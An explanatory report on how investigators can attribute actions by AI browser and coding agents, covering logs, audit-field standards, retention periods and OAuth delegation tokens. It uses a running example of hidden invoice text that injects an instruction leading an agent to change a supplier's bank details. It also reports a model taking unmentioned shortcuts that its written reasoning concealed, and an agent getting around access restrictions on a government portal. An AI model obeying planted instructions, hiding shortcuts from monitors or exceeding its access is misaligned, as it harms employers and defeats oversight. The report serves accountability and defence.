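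- **Navigation initiator** has room for the type and name of whatever started a page visit. It would be a natural place to record an agent, but Google's example leaves the type unspecified and the name blank.

A page-visit event can therefore give the time, the address and the employee's Chrome username, but it would probably look the same whether the employee or Gemini opened the page. Another field records which account was signed in to the web application, but only for Google accounts, so it would not help with the accounting service.

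The log also records little of what happened within a page. With the paid Chrome Enterprise Premium service, an employer can collect events when someone uploads, downloads, prints or pastes content. Typing into a form isn't a listed trigger, so typing the new account number would probably not create an event. For uploads, Chrome logs the attempt but not whether it succeeded.

Investigators can also miss events because of the search settings. The console shows the last seven days by default, so someone looking into a payment from last month has to change the dates. An export is limited to 100,000 rows, or 30 million for customers with Google's security investigation tool.

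An employer's Gemini records may be a better source for the conversation itself. Google includes use of Gemini in Chrome in its Gemini usage reports, which can show that an employee was using the assistant. In *Google just made it harder to ditch the Gemini paper trail*, Bonggolto (2026) reported in June that Workspace administrators were getting control over temporary chats and the deletion of conversations. Retention rules in Vault, Google's archive for legal and compliance searches, override a user's deletions. An employer with such a rule may still have the employee's request after the browsing history is gone.

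### Extensions that act as agents

An agent supplied as a browser extension can use the same tabs and session as auto browse. Chrome would normally record the agent's page visits in its history, but presumably without the Gemini icon, so they'd look like the employee's own.

The employer may nevertheless have more data about an extension than about Chrome's built-in agent. Chrome can report when an extension reads cookies, opens or closes tabs, or contacts a remote server. Google designed these reports to expose cookie theft and browser hijacking. They require a licence for its Security Operations product. In the supplier case, the reports could show that an extension had contacted an AI provider's server and changed a tab shortly before 10:42, when the accounting service logged the new number. An ordinary extension might do the same, so the investigator would also need to know what the extension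 was for.

The March release notes announced another feature, which monitors extensions for code injection and access to page data, with an early preview planned for Chrome 148. This monitoring is closer to the actions that matter, because an extension often has to read a page or run code in it to fill in a form. In April, Still and Berschadski presented Chrome's extension reports as a way to detect unusual agent activity. By August, Berschadski described more safeguards for businesses as "in the works", but the post named two records of auto browse's own actions, the work log and the tagged history, and both were shown to the employee.

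### Edge, OpenAI and Comet

Chrome's log covers managed copies of Chrome, so an employer whose staff use another browser has to look elsewhere.

Microsoft, which makes the Edge browser, also offers Purview, a service that gives administrators an audit log where exchanges with its AI assistant, Copilot, appear as separate events. This log is a better starting point than a list of page visits because it shows that someone was using the assistant. But one exchange can lead to many clicks, so an employer should test whether the log records each click separately before relying on it.

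OpenAI's browser, Atlas, was due to stop working in August 2026, so newer cases are more likely to involve ChatGPT's Chrome extension or its cloud browser. Chrome's history would mix the extension's visits with the employee's. The cloud browser runs on OpenAI's machines, so the employee's local history would show at most that they had opened ChatGPT, and the employer would have to ask OpenAI for a record of the cloud browser's visits.

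A screenshot that Comet sent to Perplexity just before the agent pressed Save could show the false account number in the form. It would be better evidence than Chrome's page history, if Perplexity still had it and agreed to release it.

### Personal profiles, private windows and deleted history

A Chrome profile is a separate set of cookies, history and settings. An employee can have a work profile and a personal one on the same computer, and what the employer receives depends on whether it manages the whole browser or only the work profile. When someone uses a managed profile on their own computer, Chrome leaves the device's name and the operating-system username out of the log. On a company-managed browser, some events from personal accounts can reach the log, since Google's descriptions of them show the account's address with everything before the domain hidden. If the employee uses a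 personal profile on an unmanaged computer, the employer should expect to receive nothing from Chrome, even if the employee was signed in to the company's accounting service.

Private windows leave less of a gap in the browsing record for Gemini than for other agents. Chrome keeps no browsing history in Incognito, its private mode, but Gemini in Chrome didn't work there at launch, according to TechRepublic's *Google Touts ‘Biggest Upgrade to Chrome in Its History’ With Gemini AI*. Users can allow other companies' extensions to run in Incognito, so an extension agent could act there without leaving a history entry. Administrators can disable Incognito completely or, from Chrome 147, block it for chosen sites, such as a company's accounting service.

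Users can ordinarily delete their Chrome history, including the entries with the Gemini icon. Deleting it doesn't erase events Chrome has already sent to the employer, and Gemini chats have their own deletion controls. An employer can forbid deletion through a Chrome policy, though a user with enough control over the computer may still be able to remove the history file. Missing history is weak evidence of wrongdoing, because people clear it for many reasons and Chrome normally discards entries after about 90 days.

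### Who can rely on which record

| Record | Identifies the agent? | Who can normally read it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work log in the tab | Yes | The user | Google doesn't present it as an archive |
| Chrome history | Yes, by page | The user | No typed values; the user can usually delete it |
| Gemini chats | Yes | The user; the employer if it retains Workspace chats | Records the conversation, not necessarily each click |
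| Chrome log events | No, as of May 2026 | The employer | The same username for both |
| Extension reports | Names the extension | An employer with the required licence | Don't cover Chrome's built-in agent |

An outside auditor has to consider who could have altered the records or left something out. The employee controls the local history, and the employer decides which events to collect. Chrome log events are stronger than the local history in one respect, because Google holds a copy and the employer can forward events to another company's system. But the browser on the employee's computer generates the reports, and the copies contain no more information than the original about who chose an action.

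Auditors often can't inspect a provider's systems, so they depend on independent certifications. When Google first offered Gemini in Chrome to Workspace customers, it warned that its existing certifications, including SOC 2, did not yet cover the feature. For SOC 2, an outside accountant examines a provider's controls. An auditor would need to check whether the certifications covered the feature on the date of the action. For a disputed payment, the best evidence would be agreement between records held by different parties, such as the employer's retained chat and the accounting company's log.

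### What the browser would hold in the supplier case

Suppose the employee used auto browse in a Workspace account, and the accounting service logged the change at 10:42. If the employee hasn't cleared the history, Chrome might show a visit to the supplier's page at 10:40 with the Gemini icon beside it. Gemini Apps Activity might hold the request to update the bank details from the invoice. If the employer had turned on page-visit reporting, its log could show the same visit under the employee's username, without indicating that an agent was involved.

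Together these records would make the agent the most likely source of the change. The icon shows that Gemini was on the page two minutes earlier, and the chat shows that the employee had asked for this kind of edit. The employee could still have taken over the tab and typed the number, and the history wouldn't show it. A surviving work log might show who typed it, if it recorded the handover or the agent's typing.

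The false number would appear in the accounting company's log and in the invoice's hidden white text. The browser's history and the employer's log would contain neither the number nor the hidden sentence. Gemini's chat might include the number if the agent reported what it had entered, and the investigator could then match it to the hidden text.

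## What an activity log must contain, and what current logs leave out

In the supplier case, neither the computer's event log nor the browser's history recorded the false account number or the hidden sentence it came from. The program that runs the agent can more easily record both, because it passes the invoice to the model and carries out the actions the model chooses. Whether it does depends on which fields its developer decided to log and how the customer configured it.

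### The fields an investigator needs

An agent acts by calling tools, which are functions for tasks such as reading a file, filling in a form or sending a message. An investigator needs eight log fields to reconstruct what happened. The table shows what each field contains in the case of the changed bank details, and which of the five earlier questions it helps to answer.

| Field | In the supplier case | Question it helps to answer |
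|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The request to update the bank details, and who typed it | On whose instruction? |
| Agent and version | The product, its version, the model and an identifier for this run | Which agent instance? |
| Tool called | The browser function that filled in the form and clicked Save | Which program sent the request? |
| Arguments | The supplier's record and the new account number | Under what authority? (Did the instruction cover this number?) |
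| Result | The invoice's text, and later the page confirming the change | On whose instruction? |
| Authority in force | The employee's account, its permissions and any limits on the agent | Which account? Under what authority? |
| Approval | The prompt on the screen and the employee's response | Under what authority? |
| Time | 10:42 for the save | None alone, but it matches the entry to the accounting log |

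The log needs to include the results of tool calls, even though the accounting service already logs the change. Reading the invoice was also a tool call, and its result was the invoice's text, including the white sentence. Without that result, nothing in the log would connect the number to the stranger who chose it.

The log also has to record the permissions in force at 10:42, because a list checked weeks later shows only what the employee may do by then. In *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI*, Goli (2026), an engineer at the bank Capital One, asks for the effective permissions, the permitted tools and any time limits in force when the agent acted. Goli also wants a separate policy layer, rather than the model, to decide whether to allow an action and to record the version of the policy it applied.

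The wording of an approval prompt is as important to log as the click. An employee who agreed to "Save changes to this supplier?" did not agree to an account number. The company has a stronger argument that the employee agreed to the number if the prompt displayed it.

### Measuring a log

Few specialists dispute the need for such records. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), includes auditability and traceable identity among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. It is harder to say when a log is good enough. Nian and colleagues propose five dimensions, all of which an auditor needs for a defensible verdict:

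- **Action recoverability:** the log preserves the actions that matter, in enough detail to reconstruct them.
- **Lifecycle coverage:** it also preserves the phases around those actions, such as retries, blocked attempts and approvals.
- **Policy checkability:** an auditor can decide from the log whether the agent complied with a given rule.
- **Responsibility attribution:** the log preserves the delegation chain behind each action.
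- **Evidence integrity:** the auditor can detect later changes to the log, for example through a hash chain.

Lifecycle coverage is perhaps the least obvious of these. In the paper's example, a policy check blocks an agent's first draft of an email, a person approves the second, and the agent sends it. A log containing only the sent email does not show that the agent was retrying something the policy had stopped.

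The paper defines two metrics for action recoverability. Action Coverage Rate (ACR) is the share of policy-relevant steps about which the log preserves at least one field:

ACR = policy-relevant steps with any recorded field ÷ all policy-relevant steps

Record Fidelity (RF) covers only the steps that appear in the log. For each one, the auditor takes the minimal set of fields needed to reconstruct its outward effect and works out what fraction of them the log preserves. RF is the average of those fractions:

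RF = sum of (needed fields preserved ÷ needed fields) ÷ number of recorded steps

Suppose the agent in the supplier case took five policy-relevant steps, each of which needs four fields.

| Step | Tool | Arguments | Result | Time | Fraction preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 0.75 |
| Open the supplier's record | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.00 |
| Ask the employee to approve | No | No | No | No | Not recorded |
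| Save the new account number | Yes | No | No | Yes | 0.50 |
| Attach the invoice to the record | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 0.75 |

The log records four of the five steps, so ACR is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. RF is (0.75 + 1.00 + 0.50 + 0.75) ÷ 4 = 0.75. The log lacks the employee's approval and the text of the invoice, which the company needs most, even though both figures seem fairly high. A log that recorded only the reading of the invoice, with all four fields, would have an ACR of 0.2 and an RF of 1, and it would contain the hidden sentence. The metrics weight every field equally, so an auditor also has to check which fields are missing.

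ACR has two further weaknesses. Each organisation decides which steps count as policy-relevant, so it can raise its score by shortening the list. The calculation also requires knowing everything the agent did, which the log alone can't establish. ACR is therefore probably most useful in a trial, where a tester can watch the agent and compare its actions with the log.

For policy checkability, the paper allows three outcomes: the agent complied, it violated the rule, or the log doesn't contain enough information to decide. Suppose the company's rule is that an agent may change bank details only after an employee approves. The log above has no approval record, so nobody can tell from it whether the agent obeyed. Nian and colleagues prove a simple general result: if none of the relevant entries preserves a field that a rule requires, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent complied, however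 many events it contains. A company should therefore write its rules before it chooses its log fields. The result covers only rules that a machine can check, so it doesn't cover "Enter only details that the supplier really sent", the rule that would have mattered in this case.

The full definition of auditability requires minimum standards for seven metrics, including ACR and RF. The paper leaves the thresholds to each deployment and gives no guidance on what they should be.

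### What the paper found in existing systems

Nian and colleagues compared eleven earlier approaches, and none covered all five dimensions. Lifecycle coverage and evidence integrity were the most neglected, and only two approaches offered any protection against undetected changes. Most of the eleven were research proposals or frameworks, so the comparison doesn't show what commercial products keep internally.

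The paper also reports a scan of six open-source agent projects that produced 617 security findings, 64% of which concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. It argues that a system with such basic flaws is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That may be right, but the count is weak evidence about logging, because the scan looked for security flaws rather than missing log fields and many of the findings may be false positives. A later version of the same scanner produced 680 findings on OpenClaw and classified 615 of them as likely false positives.

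There is better evidence on how much logging slows an agent down. Aegis, a program by some of the same researchers, intercepts each tool call before it runs and records the tool, full arguments, output, time and policy decision. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so speed is a poor reason to leave out the arguments. Aegis captured only part of the delegation chain, because it identified which agent made a call more reliably than who had set that agent to work.

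### OpenTelemetry's conventions

A company whose staff use several agents also needs their logs to use the same names for the same things. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for collecting data about how software runs, is developing such names for generative AI. Its basic record is a span, which describes one operation with a start and an end. A span can contain others, so the span for an agent's whole task might contain one for each call to the model or a tool. Each span has attributes, which are named values that record details of the operation.

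OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines attributes for the agent's name, identifier and version, the model, and the conversation. Only the operation type and the AI provider are always required in a span that records an agent's run. The agent's version is required only when it is available, so a span can omit it and still follow the conventions. The provider's name is the recording software's best guess and may be wrong if another company hosts the model.

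OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* leave content out by default. Someone has to opt in to recording the messages sent to the model, the developer's standing instructions to it, and the documents an agent retrieves from a search system. If a developer turns on recording for retrieved documents, the conventions recommend including at least an identifier and a relevance score for each one. If the agent had found the invoice through a search, its span could therefore identify the invoice without preserving the hidden sentence.

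As of April 2026, the agent conventions had no standard attribute for a user's approval or for the permissions in force. Developers can add their own attributes, but then each company's logs will name them differently.

OpenTelemetry also supports sampling, in which a system keeps only some of its spans to save space. Sampling works well for finding a slow server, because the problem recurs. But a change to a bank account may happen only once, and a system that keeps one task in ten will probably discard the record of it. A company that uses these spans for audits should exempt consequential actions from sampling.

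The attribute names may still change. OpenTelemetry moved its AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 and no longer maintains the old pages (OpenTelemetry, *Moved*). Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the new repository was still marked "Development" and had no official release by 21 August. Wang, who writes for a company that sells software for exporting this data, advises treating the attributes as a versioned interface. An investigator therefore needs to find out which version an agent used on the day in question.

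### The Agent Audit Trail draft

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format designed for audits from the start. It is an individual Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that publishes many of the internet's technical standards. It has no official standing, and the August 2026 version expires in February 2027.

The draft has twelve mandatory fields, including the time, the agent's identifier and version, the session, the type of action and its outcome. Others link the entries in a hash chain. The draft is stricter than OpenTelemetry about identifying the agent, and it adds a field for whether the recorder wrote the entry before, during or after the action.

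A log entry written after an action can't show that a check took place first. For systems that the European Union's AI Act classes as high-risk, the draft requires two entries for any change to an outside system, one with the decision to allow it and one with the result. It also recommends that a separate component write the log, at least where the agent has a verified identity, because an agent that writes its own log could leave out actions.

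The draft forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log, which stores hashes of them instead. A hash is a short value computed from data, and any change to the data almost certainly produces a different hash. In the supplier case, the entry for the save would contain a hash of the arguments. The investigator already has the false number from the accounting log, so they could reconstruct the arguments, compute their hash and compare it with the logged one. A match would show that the agent sent that number. The same method works for the invoice if the employee still has a copy. If the invoice is lost, the investigator can't learn what it contained from the hash.

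Hashes also protect short values poorly. An eight-digit account number has 100 million possibilities, and someone who knows the other arguments could try them all on an ordinary computer. Sharif describes the hash of an action's full content as impossible to reverse, which is true only if nobody can guess the content.

A bigger gap for attribution is that the draft has no mandatory or optional field for the person on whose behalf the agent acted. One optional field identifies a person who overrode the agent, preferably by role or pseudonym. Another records the method of authorisation, such as an access token, but not what the token permitted. A log could therefore follow the format fully and still omit the answer to the fourth question, on whose instruction the agent acted.

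### Microsoft's records for Copilot

An entry in Microsoft's audit log for Copilot records the user, the time, the application and the files or other resources that Copilot drew on. The text of the conversation is stored separately, and an organisation's compliance staff can search for it. An administrator can therefore check who used Copilot with a sensitive file without reading what they asked.

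It also makes the list of files very important. In 2025 Microsoft corrected a fault in which the log could show that an employee had used Copilot but omit the file it had read. In the terms of *Auditable Agents*, the action was covered but its record had low fidelity. An administrator who searched for everyone who had opened the file would have found nothing and had no reason to suspect an error. Correcting such a fault doesn't restore the missing entries, so an empty search result from the affected period is weak evidence that nobody used Copilot to read a file.

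### Anthropic's records for Claude Code

Anthropic offers business customers far more content through its Compliance API, which lets an organisation retrieve records of its staff's use of Claude. In August 2026 Anthropic extended the API to Claude Code, a coding agent, and Cowork, an agent for office work. According to Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*, each record includes a verified user ID, an organisation ID, identifiers for the session and its messages, and timestamps.

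According to Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*, a transcript contains the user's prompts, Claude's replies, the model behind each reply, and the tool calls with their inputs and results. For sessions on a user's machine, Anthropic builds the transcript from requests that reach its servers and installs nothing on the device. The transcript therefore shows what Claude received and returned, but not everything that happened on the computer. If Claude Code runs a script that deletes a folder, the transcript will contain the command and any output, which may not mention the folder.

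The API also covers chats in Claude's Chrome extension, though Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ* lists that coverage as a beta. If the employee in the supplier case had used the extension, the transcript could contain the request, the invoice's text and the number that Claude typed. But the transcript replaces PDFs and images with placeholders, so the hidden sentence would be missing if the extension had sent the invoice to the model as a PDF. If it had sent text, the API would cut each result at 10,000 bytes by default. To be sure of seeing the end, the investigator would have to request the longer version, which allows up to about one megabyte.

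Transcripts also leave out Claude's written reasoning, the developer's standing instructions and the tool definitions. All messages that Anthropic reconstructs from a single model call have the same timestamp, which may not match the exact moment of a click. Transcripts do label replies that the user's software supplied as conversation history if Anthropic couldn't match them to a response it had captured. The label helps investigators avoid treating unverified replies as Claude's own.

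The API doesn't cover Claude Code at all when it runs through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud platforms, when the user signs in with an API key, or when the session itself runs in the cloud. It also excludes sessions where the customer has arranged for Anthropic to keep no data. Recording starts only once the organisation enables the API, so Anthropic advises enabling it before staff get access to Claude.

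A request for an unavailable transcript returns the same "not found" error whether the session never existed, has expired, belongs to an organisation the investigator can't access or falls under a no-retention arrangement. The investigator therefore can't conclude from the error that no agent ran.

The Hacker News' *Securing Claude Code* (2026) identifies further gaps: local configurations, the activity of other companies' models, and hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points. The article promotes the products of Token Security, which has an interest in finding such gaps, but these follow from Anthropic's own description of how it captures sessions. The article also cites a survey of 418 IT and security professionals, commissioned by Token Security. Of these, 68% thought they had a good view of their organisation's AI agents, but 82% had come across an agent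 in the previous year that the responsible staff hadn't known about. If an unknown agent makes a change, a detailed transcript of a different agent doesn't help to trace it.

Customers can fill part of the gap with OpenTelemetry data from Claude Code. This data includes device details such as the folder in use, and it goes to the customer's own storage. It uses the same user and organisation identifiers as the Compliance API, so an investigator can match records from the two sources.

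The comparison below uses the eight fields from the start of this section.

| Field | OpenTelemetry conventions | Agent Audit Trail draft | Claude transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Opt-in | Hash, optional | Full text |
| Agent and version | If available | Required | Product and model |
| Tool called | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Arguments | Opt-in | Hash | Yes, shortened by default |
| Result | Opt-in | Hash | Text only, shortened by default |
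| Authority in force | No standard field | Method only, optional | No field |
| Approval | No standard field | Some decisions and overrides | No field |
| Time | Start and end | Yes | Time of the model call |

All three are weakest on authority and approval, probably because the permissions belong to another system, such as the accounting service, and the agent's software may have no record of them. A company that wants these fields has to collect them itself.

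### How long the records last

| Record | Usual period |
|---|---|
| Claude sessions on users' machines, through the Compliance API | 6 years, unless the customer sets another period |
| The same, for organisations set up for US health-privacy rules | 30 days at most |
| Claude Code data under standard commercial terms | 30 days |
| Claude Code data from consumers | 5 years if they allow its use to improve models, otherwise 30 days |
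| Cowork sessions in the cloud | No default period |
| OpenTelemetry data | Whatever the company that stores it decides |
| Agent Audit Trail draft | At least 12 months recommended for high-risk systems, 6 for others |

Retention periods for Claude Code vary widely because the Compliance API has its own retention rules, as Anthropic's *API and data retention* explains. A business that has enabled this API may have a transcript from years ago, while Anthropic's standard for other commercial data is 30 days. A firm that pays its invoices after 30 days could lose the ordinary record before the supplier notices a problem.

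Investigations can start much later than that. Goli describes an OpenAI agent that got around access restrictions on an Australian government portal on 18 June 2026 and reached non-public files. The agency responsible, Services Australia, learned of it on 10 September, 84 days later. A log kept for only 30 days would have been deleted almost eight weeks before then.

With a short retention period, part of a record can also expire before the rest. Anthropic applies the period to each model call separately, so the beginning of a long session expires first. The user usually gives the instruction there, so an investigator could be left with the action but not the request behind it. Extending the period later doesn't restore messages that have already expired. The law may require a company to keep some of these records longer than its supplier does by default.

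### Whether written reasoning explains an action

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they act. In the supplier case, this might include "the invoice tells AI systems to use a different account", which would lead the investigator to the hidden sentence. This makes the reasoning worth keeping, but neither Claude's transcripts nor the Agent Audit Trail format keeps it. The format's draft allows a hash of the reasoning, which someone can use to confirm a copy they already have.

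A model's written reasoning may not fully explain an action, because it may leave out what influenced the action. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but this didn't mean that the model took fewer, since the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An auditor who relied on the reasoning could have mistaken the fall for better behaviour. Google gives the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

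Those percentages come from one training run and concern shortcuts, so they don't predict how often an agent would fail to mention a hidden instruction. But even at the lower figure, some shortcuts went unmentioned. An employer reading a log also can't know whether its supplier made a similar mistake in training.

The log should therefore label reasoning as text that the model produced, not as a "cause". If the reasoning mentions the white sentence, the investigator can check the invoice, but the lack of a mention doesn't rule the invoice out.

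Another approach is to trace the action back through the recorded inputs. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, built a system that takes a question, such as where an argument came from, and looks for the earlier step that supplied it. It works roughly as follows:

1. The system writes an alternative to the agent's action that leaves out the value in question.
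2. Three small AI models each read the history and compare the real action with the alternative.
3. The system measures which parts of the history most affect each model's preference, and gives more weight to parts related to the question.
4. If all three models rank the same step first, the system chooses it. Otherwise another model picks from their leading candidates.

The system found the right source 64.5% of the time on Liu and colleagues' own benchmark, against 60.4% for the best method that used a leading commercial model. Because it is wrong more than a third of the time, it can suggest where to look but can't settle a dispute. Liu and colleagues also claim only to explain the visible history, not what happened inside the model that acted. In the supplier case, the system might well point to the invoice, but only if the log had kept the invoice's text rather than a hash of it.

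### How much content to keep

Recording full content is useful because investigators can't predict which details they will need. For example, someone designing a log for an accounts department would be unlikely to include a field for white text on an invoice, which could hide instructions to an AI agent.

A full record of an agent's work also records the employee's work, which is the argument against keeping one. Anthropic doesn't mask web addresses, credentials or personal data in its transcripts, and warns customers to treat the transcripts as sensitive. If an employee pastes in a doctor's letter for help with a leave request, the letter may stay in a file that the employer can read for six years. A password in a prompt also stays in the log, which makes the log attractive to thieves.

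Such logs can conflict with data minimisation, the principle in European privacy law that an organisation should collect only the personal data it needs. Nian and colleagues argue that companies should respond by designing better records, using selective recording, redaction and encryption. They don't establish which methods would preserve enough detail for an audit, and each has a drawback in the supplier case.

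Selective recording matches the amount of detail recorded to the risk. Goli suggests less telemetry for an agent that summarises public documents than for one that can move money or change records. But the harmful sentence arrived when the agent read a file, a low-risk action, so a log that kept full details only for the save would miss it. A company could instead hold all the content until the task ends, then delete it unless the agent has done something consequential. The log of the supplier change would then include the invoice, while the doctor's letter would normally be deleted the same day.

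Redaction removes sensitive details before storage. It works well for passwords, which an investigator rarely needs to read. But a filter that masks bank account numbers, as many companies would want, would remove the false number from the agent's log. The investigator would then have to rely on the accounting service to find out what the agent had entered.

The Agent Audit Trail draft keeps the content in a separate store with its own access controls and links it to the main log by a record identifier, so the company can delete the content before the log. If the company later has to erase an entry that contains personal data, the draft replaces the entry with a marker that gives the time and reason for the deletion. The marker can include a hash of the deleted content, which could still be used to verify a copy that someone else had kept. It would make sense to keep payment details at least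 until the supplier has confirmed that the money arrived.

A company can also limit who reads the content. Anthropic keeps its activity feed for six years. The feed records who did what and when, but not the text of prompts or replies, and reading transcripts requires a more powerful key. An employer could give its security staff the feed for routine checks and reserve the transcripts for a named investigator with a specific case. This would give employees some protection from casual reading, and an employee whose name appeared beside a false account number could still ask the investigator to retrieve the transcript.

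## Credentials that name both the agent and the person it acts for

The agent's provider may hold a detailed transcript of the supplier change, but the accounting company can't see it, and its own log shows only the employee's name. If the request had carried a credential naming both the employee and the agent, the accounting company could have logged both without relying on anyone else's records. A standard for putting two names in one credential has existed since 2020, but getting services, employers and agent developers to use it is harder than defining it.

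### Impersonation and delegation

OAuth is the usual standard for giving one program limited access to an account at another service. When someone connects a scheduling app to their calendar, an authorisation server asks them to agree and then issues the app an access token, so the app never learns the password. South, Marro and colleagues (2025) argue in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* that access for an AI agent can work in much the same way.

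Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *RFC 8693*, an OAuth extension for exchanging one token for another, distinguish two arrangements:

- **Impersonation:** the agent presents a credential that identifies only the employee. Within the rights that the credential grants, the service can't tell the agent from the employee.
- **Delegation:** the agent keeps its own identity, and the credential names both the agent and the employee it represents.

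A browser agent that uses the employee's cookie is an extreme case of impersonation, because the cookie usually gives it all the employee's rights at that site. An impersonation token can be much narrower, for example limited to one service, an hour, or a single request. That limits the damage an agent can do, but the service's log still shows only the employee.

Other parts of the system may hold more information. For example, the employer's authorisation server could have a record that an agent asked for a token at 10:41, even though the token named only the employee. An investigator who finds only one name in the accounting log should therefore check the authorisation server's log as well.

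### Exchanging one token for another

In the supplier case, a token exchange could go like this:

1. The employee signs in to the employer's authorisation server, which issues a signed token about the employee (the subject token).
2. The agent obtains a signed token about itself (the actor token).
3. The agent sends both to the authorisation server and asks for a token to use at the accounting service.
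4. The server checks both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for this employee. The employee's token can contain a "may_act" claim, which names a party that is eligible to do so.
5. The server returns a new token, and the agent sends it to the accounting service with the request to change the bank details.

The agent's message in step 3 has these main parts:

| Parameter | Value in the supplier case | Required? |
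|---|---|---|
| grant_type | The code for a token exchange | Yes |
| subject_token | The token about the employee | Yes |
| subject_token_type | The format of that token | Yes |
| actor_token | The token about the agent | No |
| actor_token_type | The format of that token | Only with an actor token |
| audience | The accounting service | No |
| scope | Permission to read suppliers and edit their bank details | No |

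If the agent leaves out the actor token, the server can only issue an impersonation token. Even when the agent sends both the subject and actor tokens, the server's policy determines whether the new token names both the agent and the person. An employer that wants both names in the accounting log has to set that policy, because a server can support RFC 8693 without issuing tokens that include them.

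The exchange doesn't tie the new token closely to the old ones. If the employer cancels the employee's token at 10:43, the agent's token may keep working until it expires, unless the employer has built a way to pass on the cancellation. This is a good reason to issue tokens that last only a few minutes. One example in RFC 8693 lasts 60 seconds.

### The token and the log it makes possible

Suppose the accounting company trusts tokens from the employer's authorisation server and lets agents change supplier records through an API, a programming interface, instead of its web pages. The new token could be a JSON Web Token, which is a signed list of named values called claims. Its contents might be:

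```
{
  "iss": "buyer-authorisation-server",
  "aud": "accounting-service",
  "sub": "employee@buyer.example",
  "scope": "suppliers.read suppliers.edit-bank",
  "iat": 1793702460,
  "exp": 1793702760,
  "jti": "T-5531",
  "act": {
    "iss": "agent-provider",
    "sub": "invoice-agent/run-8841"
  }
}
```

The outer "iss" claim identifies the server that issued the token, and "aud" identifies the service that should accept it. The outer "sub", for subject, identifies the employee. The "act" claim identifies the actor, here one run of an invoice agent, and the provider that assigned its name. The two long numbers give the times of issue and expiry, 10:41 and 10:46, in seconds since the start of 1970. "jti" is the token's own identifier. The server signs all of these claims, so the agent can't substitute another employee's name without invalidating the signature.

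The accounting application could then log:

| Log field | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10:42 | The application's clock |
| On behalf of | employee@buyer.example | "sub" |
| Performed by | invoice-agent/run-8841 | "act" |
| Permission | suppliers.edit-bank | "scope" |
| Token | T-5531 | "jti" |
| Change | Supplier 2207, old and new account numbers | The request |

This log identifies the account, the agent instance and part of the authority. The employee, whose name used to appear alone, now has some evidence that an agent sent the false number. If the provider uses the same run number in its own records, the investigator can also ask it for the transcript of run 8841 and find the invoice there. The accounting log still doesn't contain the employee's wording or the hidden sentence.

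Suppose now that the invoice agent hands the final step to a second agent that specialises in accounting records. The second agent exchanges the token for a new one, and the server nests one "act" claim inside another:

```
"act": {
  "sub": "records-agent/run-8842",
  "act": {
    "sub": "invoice-agent/run-8841"
  }
}
```

The outermost actor is the one making the request. Actors nested more deeply acted earlier, so the claim lists the delegation chain from the latest agent back to the earliest. RFC 8693 treats the earlier actors as information only, and a service must use just the token's top-level claims and the current actor to decide whether to allow a request. The accounting company therefore shouldn't refuse this request over distrust of the invoice agent, but it can log that agent's name for investigators to use.

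The chain includes only handoffs in which a token was exchanged. If the invoice agent gives its own token to the records agent instead, the log will show run 8841 making the change. The agents don't sign their own entries in the chain, so anyone reading it must trust the server that signed the final token.

### Software or instance

The agent's provider chose to put a run number in the example. RFC 8693 also allows a name like "invoice-agent", which thousands of runs could share. The actor can also be a person. In the standard's own delegation example, it is an administrator's account, so an "act" claim alone is not evidence that an AI agent was involved.

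*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft from April, aims to standardise the meaning of these fields. In the draft, "client_id" refers to the software's registration with the authorisation server, "sub" to the principal who authorised the action, and the "sub" inside "act" to the actor using that authority. Another field classifies the actor, which would let a service distinguish an AI agent from an administrator automatically.

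The IETF hasn't settled what an agent's identifier should refer to. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that participants in a joint session of two IETF working groups in San Francisco discussed how OAuth's client identifiers don't clearly distinguish a piece of software from a particular running copy of it. The distinction matters for agents. If an update made the invoice agent more likely to obey hidden text, its developer needs to know the software version to find the other companies at risk. An investigator trying to explain one supplier's missing payment needs to know which run handled it.

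Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, propose giving IDs to instances of AI systems. They define an instance by its user and its context window, the text a model can draw on at one time, so an instance is roughly one chat session. Regenerating a response creates a new instance. Each ID has a unique identifier and attributes such as the deployer's name, safety certifications or past incidents. They compare an ID to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one aircraft and can also be used to find the maintenance records of its parts. An instance's ID could link to the instance that created it, so that someone who finds a harmful sub-agent can trace the agent that started it.

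A service has to consider three kinds of fraud before it trusts such an ID. An attacker might alter a genuine ID on its way to the service, which ordinary encryption protects against, or invent one in a deployer's name, which the deployer's digital signature protects against. An attacker might also attach a genuine ID to a different agent. The copied ID would still have a valid signature, so the deployer also needs to bind each ID to what its agent sends. Chan and colleagues recommend limited trials, mainly for agents that handle money or contact people, and think services should still admit agents without IDs. They would include the user's identity only where the stakes are high.

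South and colleagues propose a credential that contains the agent's identity and properties, the permissions the user has delegated, information about the user, and signatures. A service should be able to use the credential to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that the person has permitted the action.

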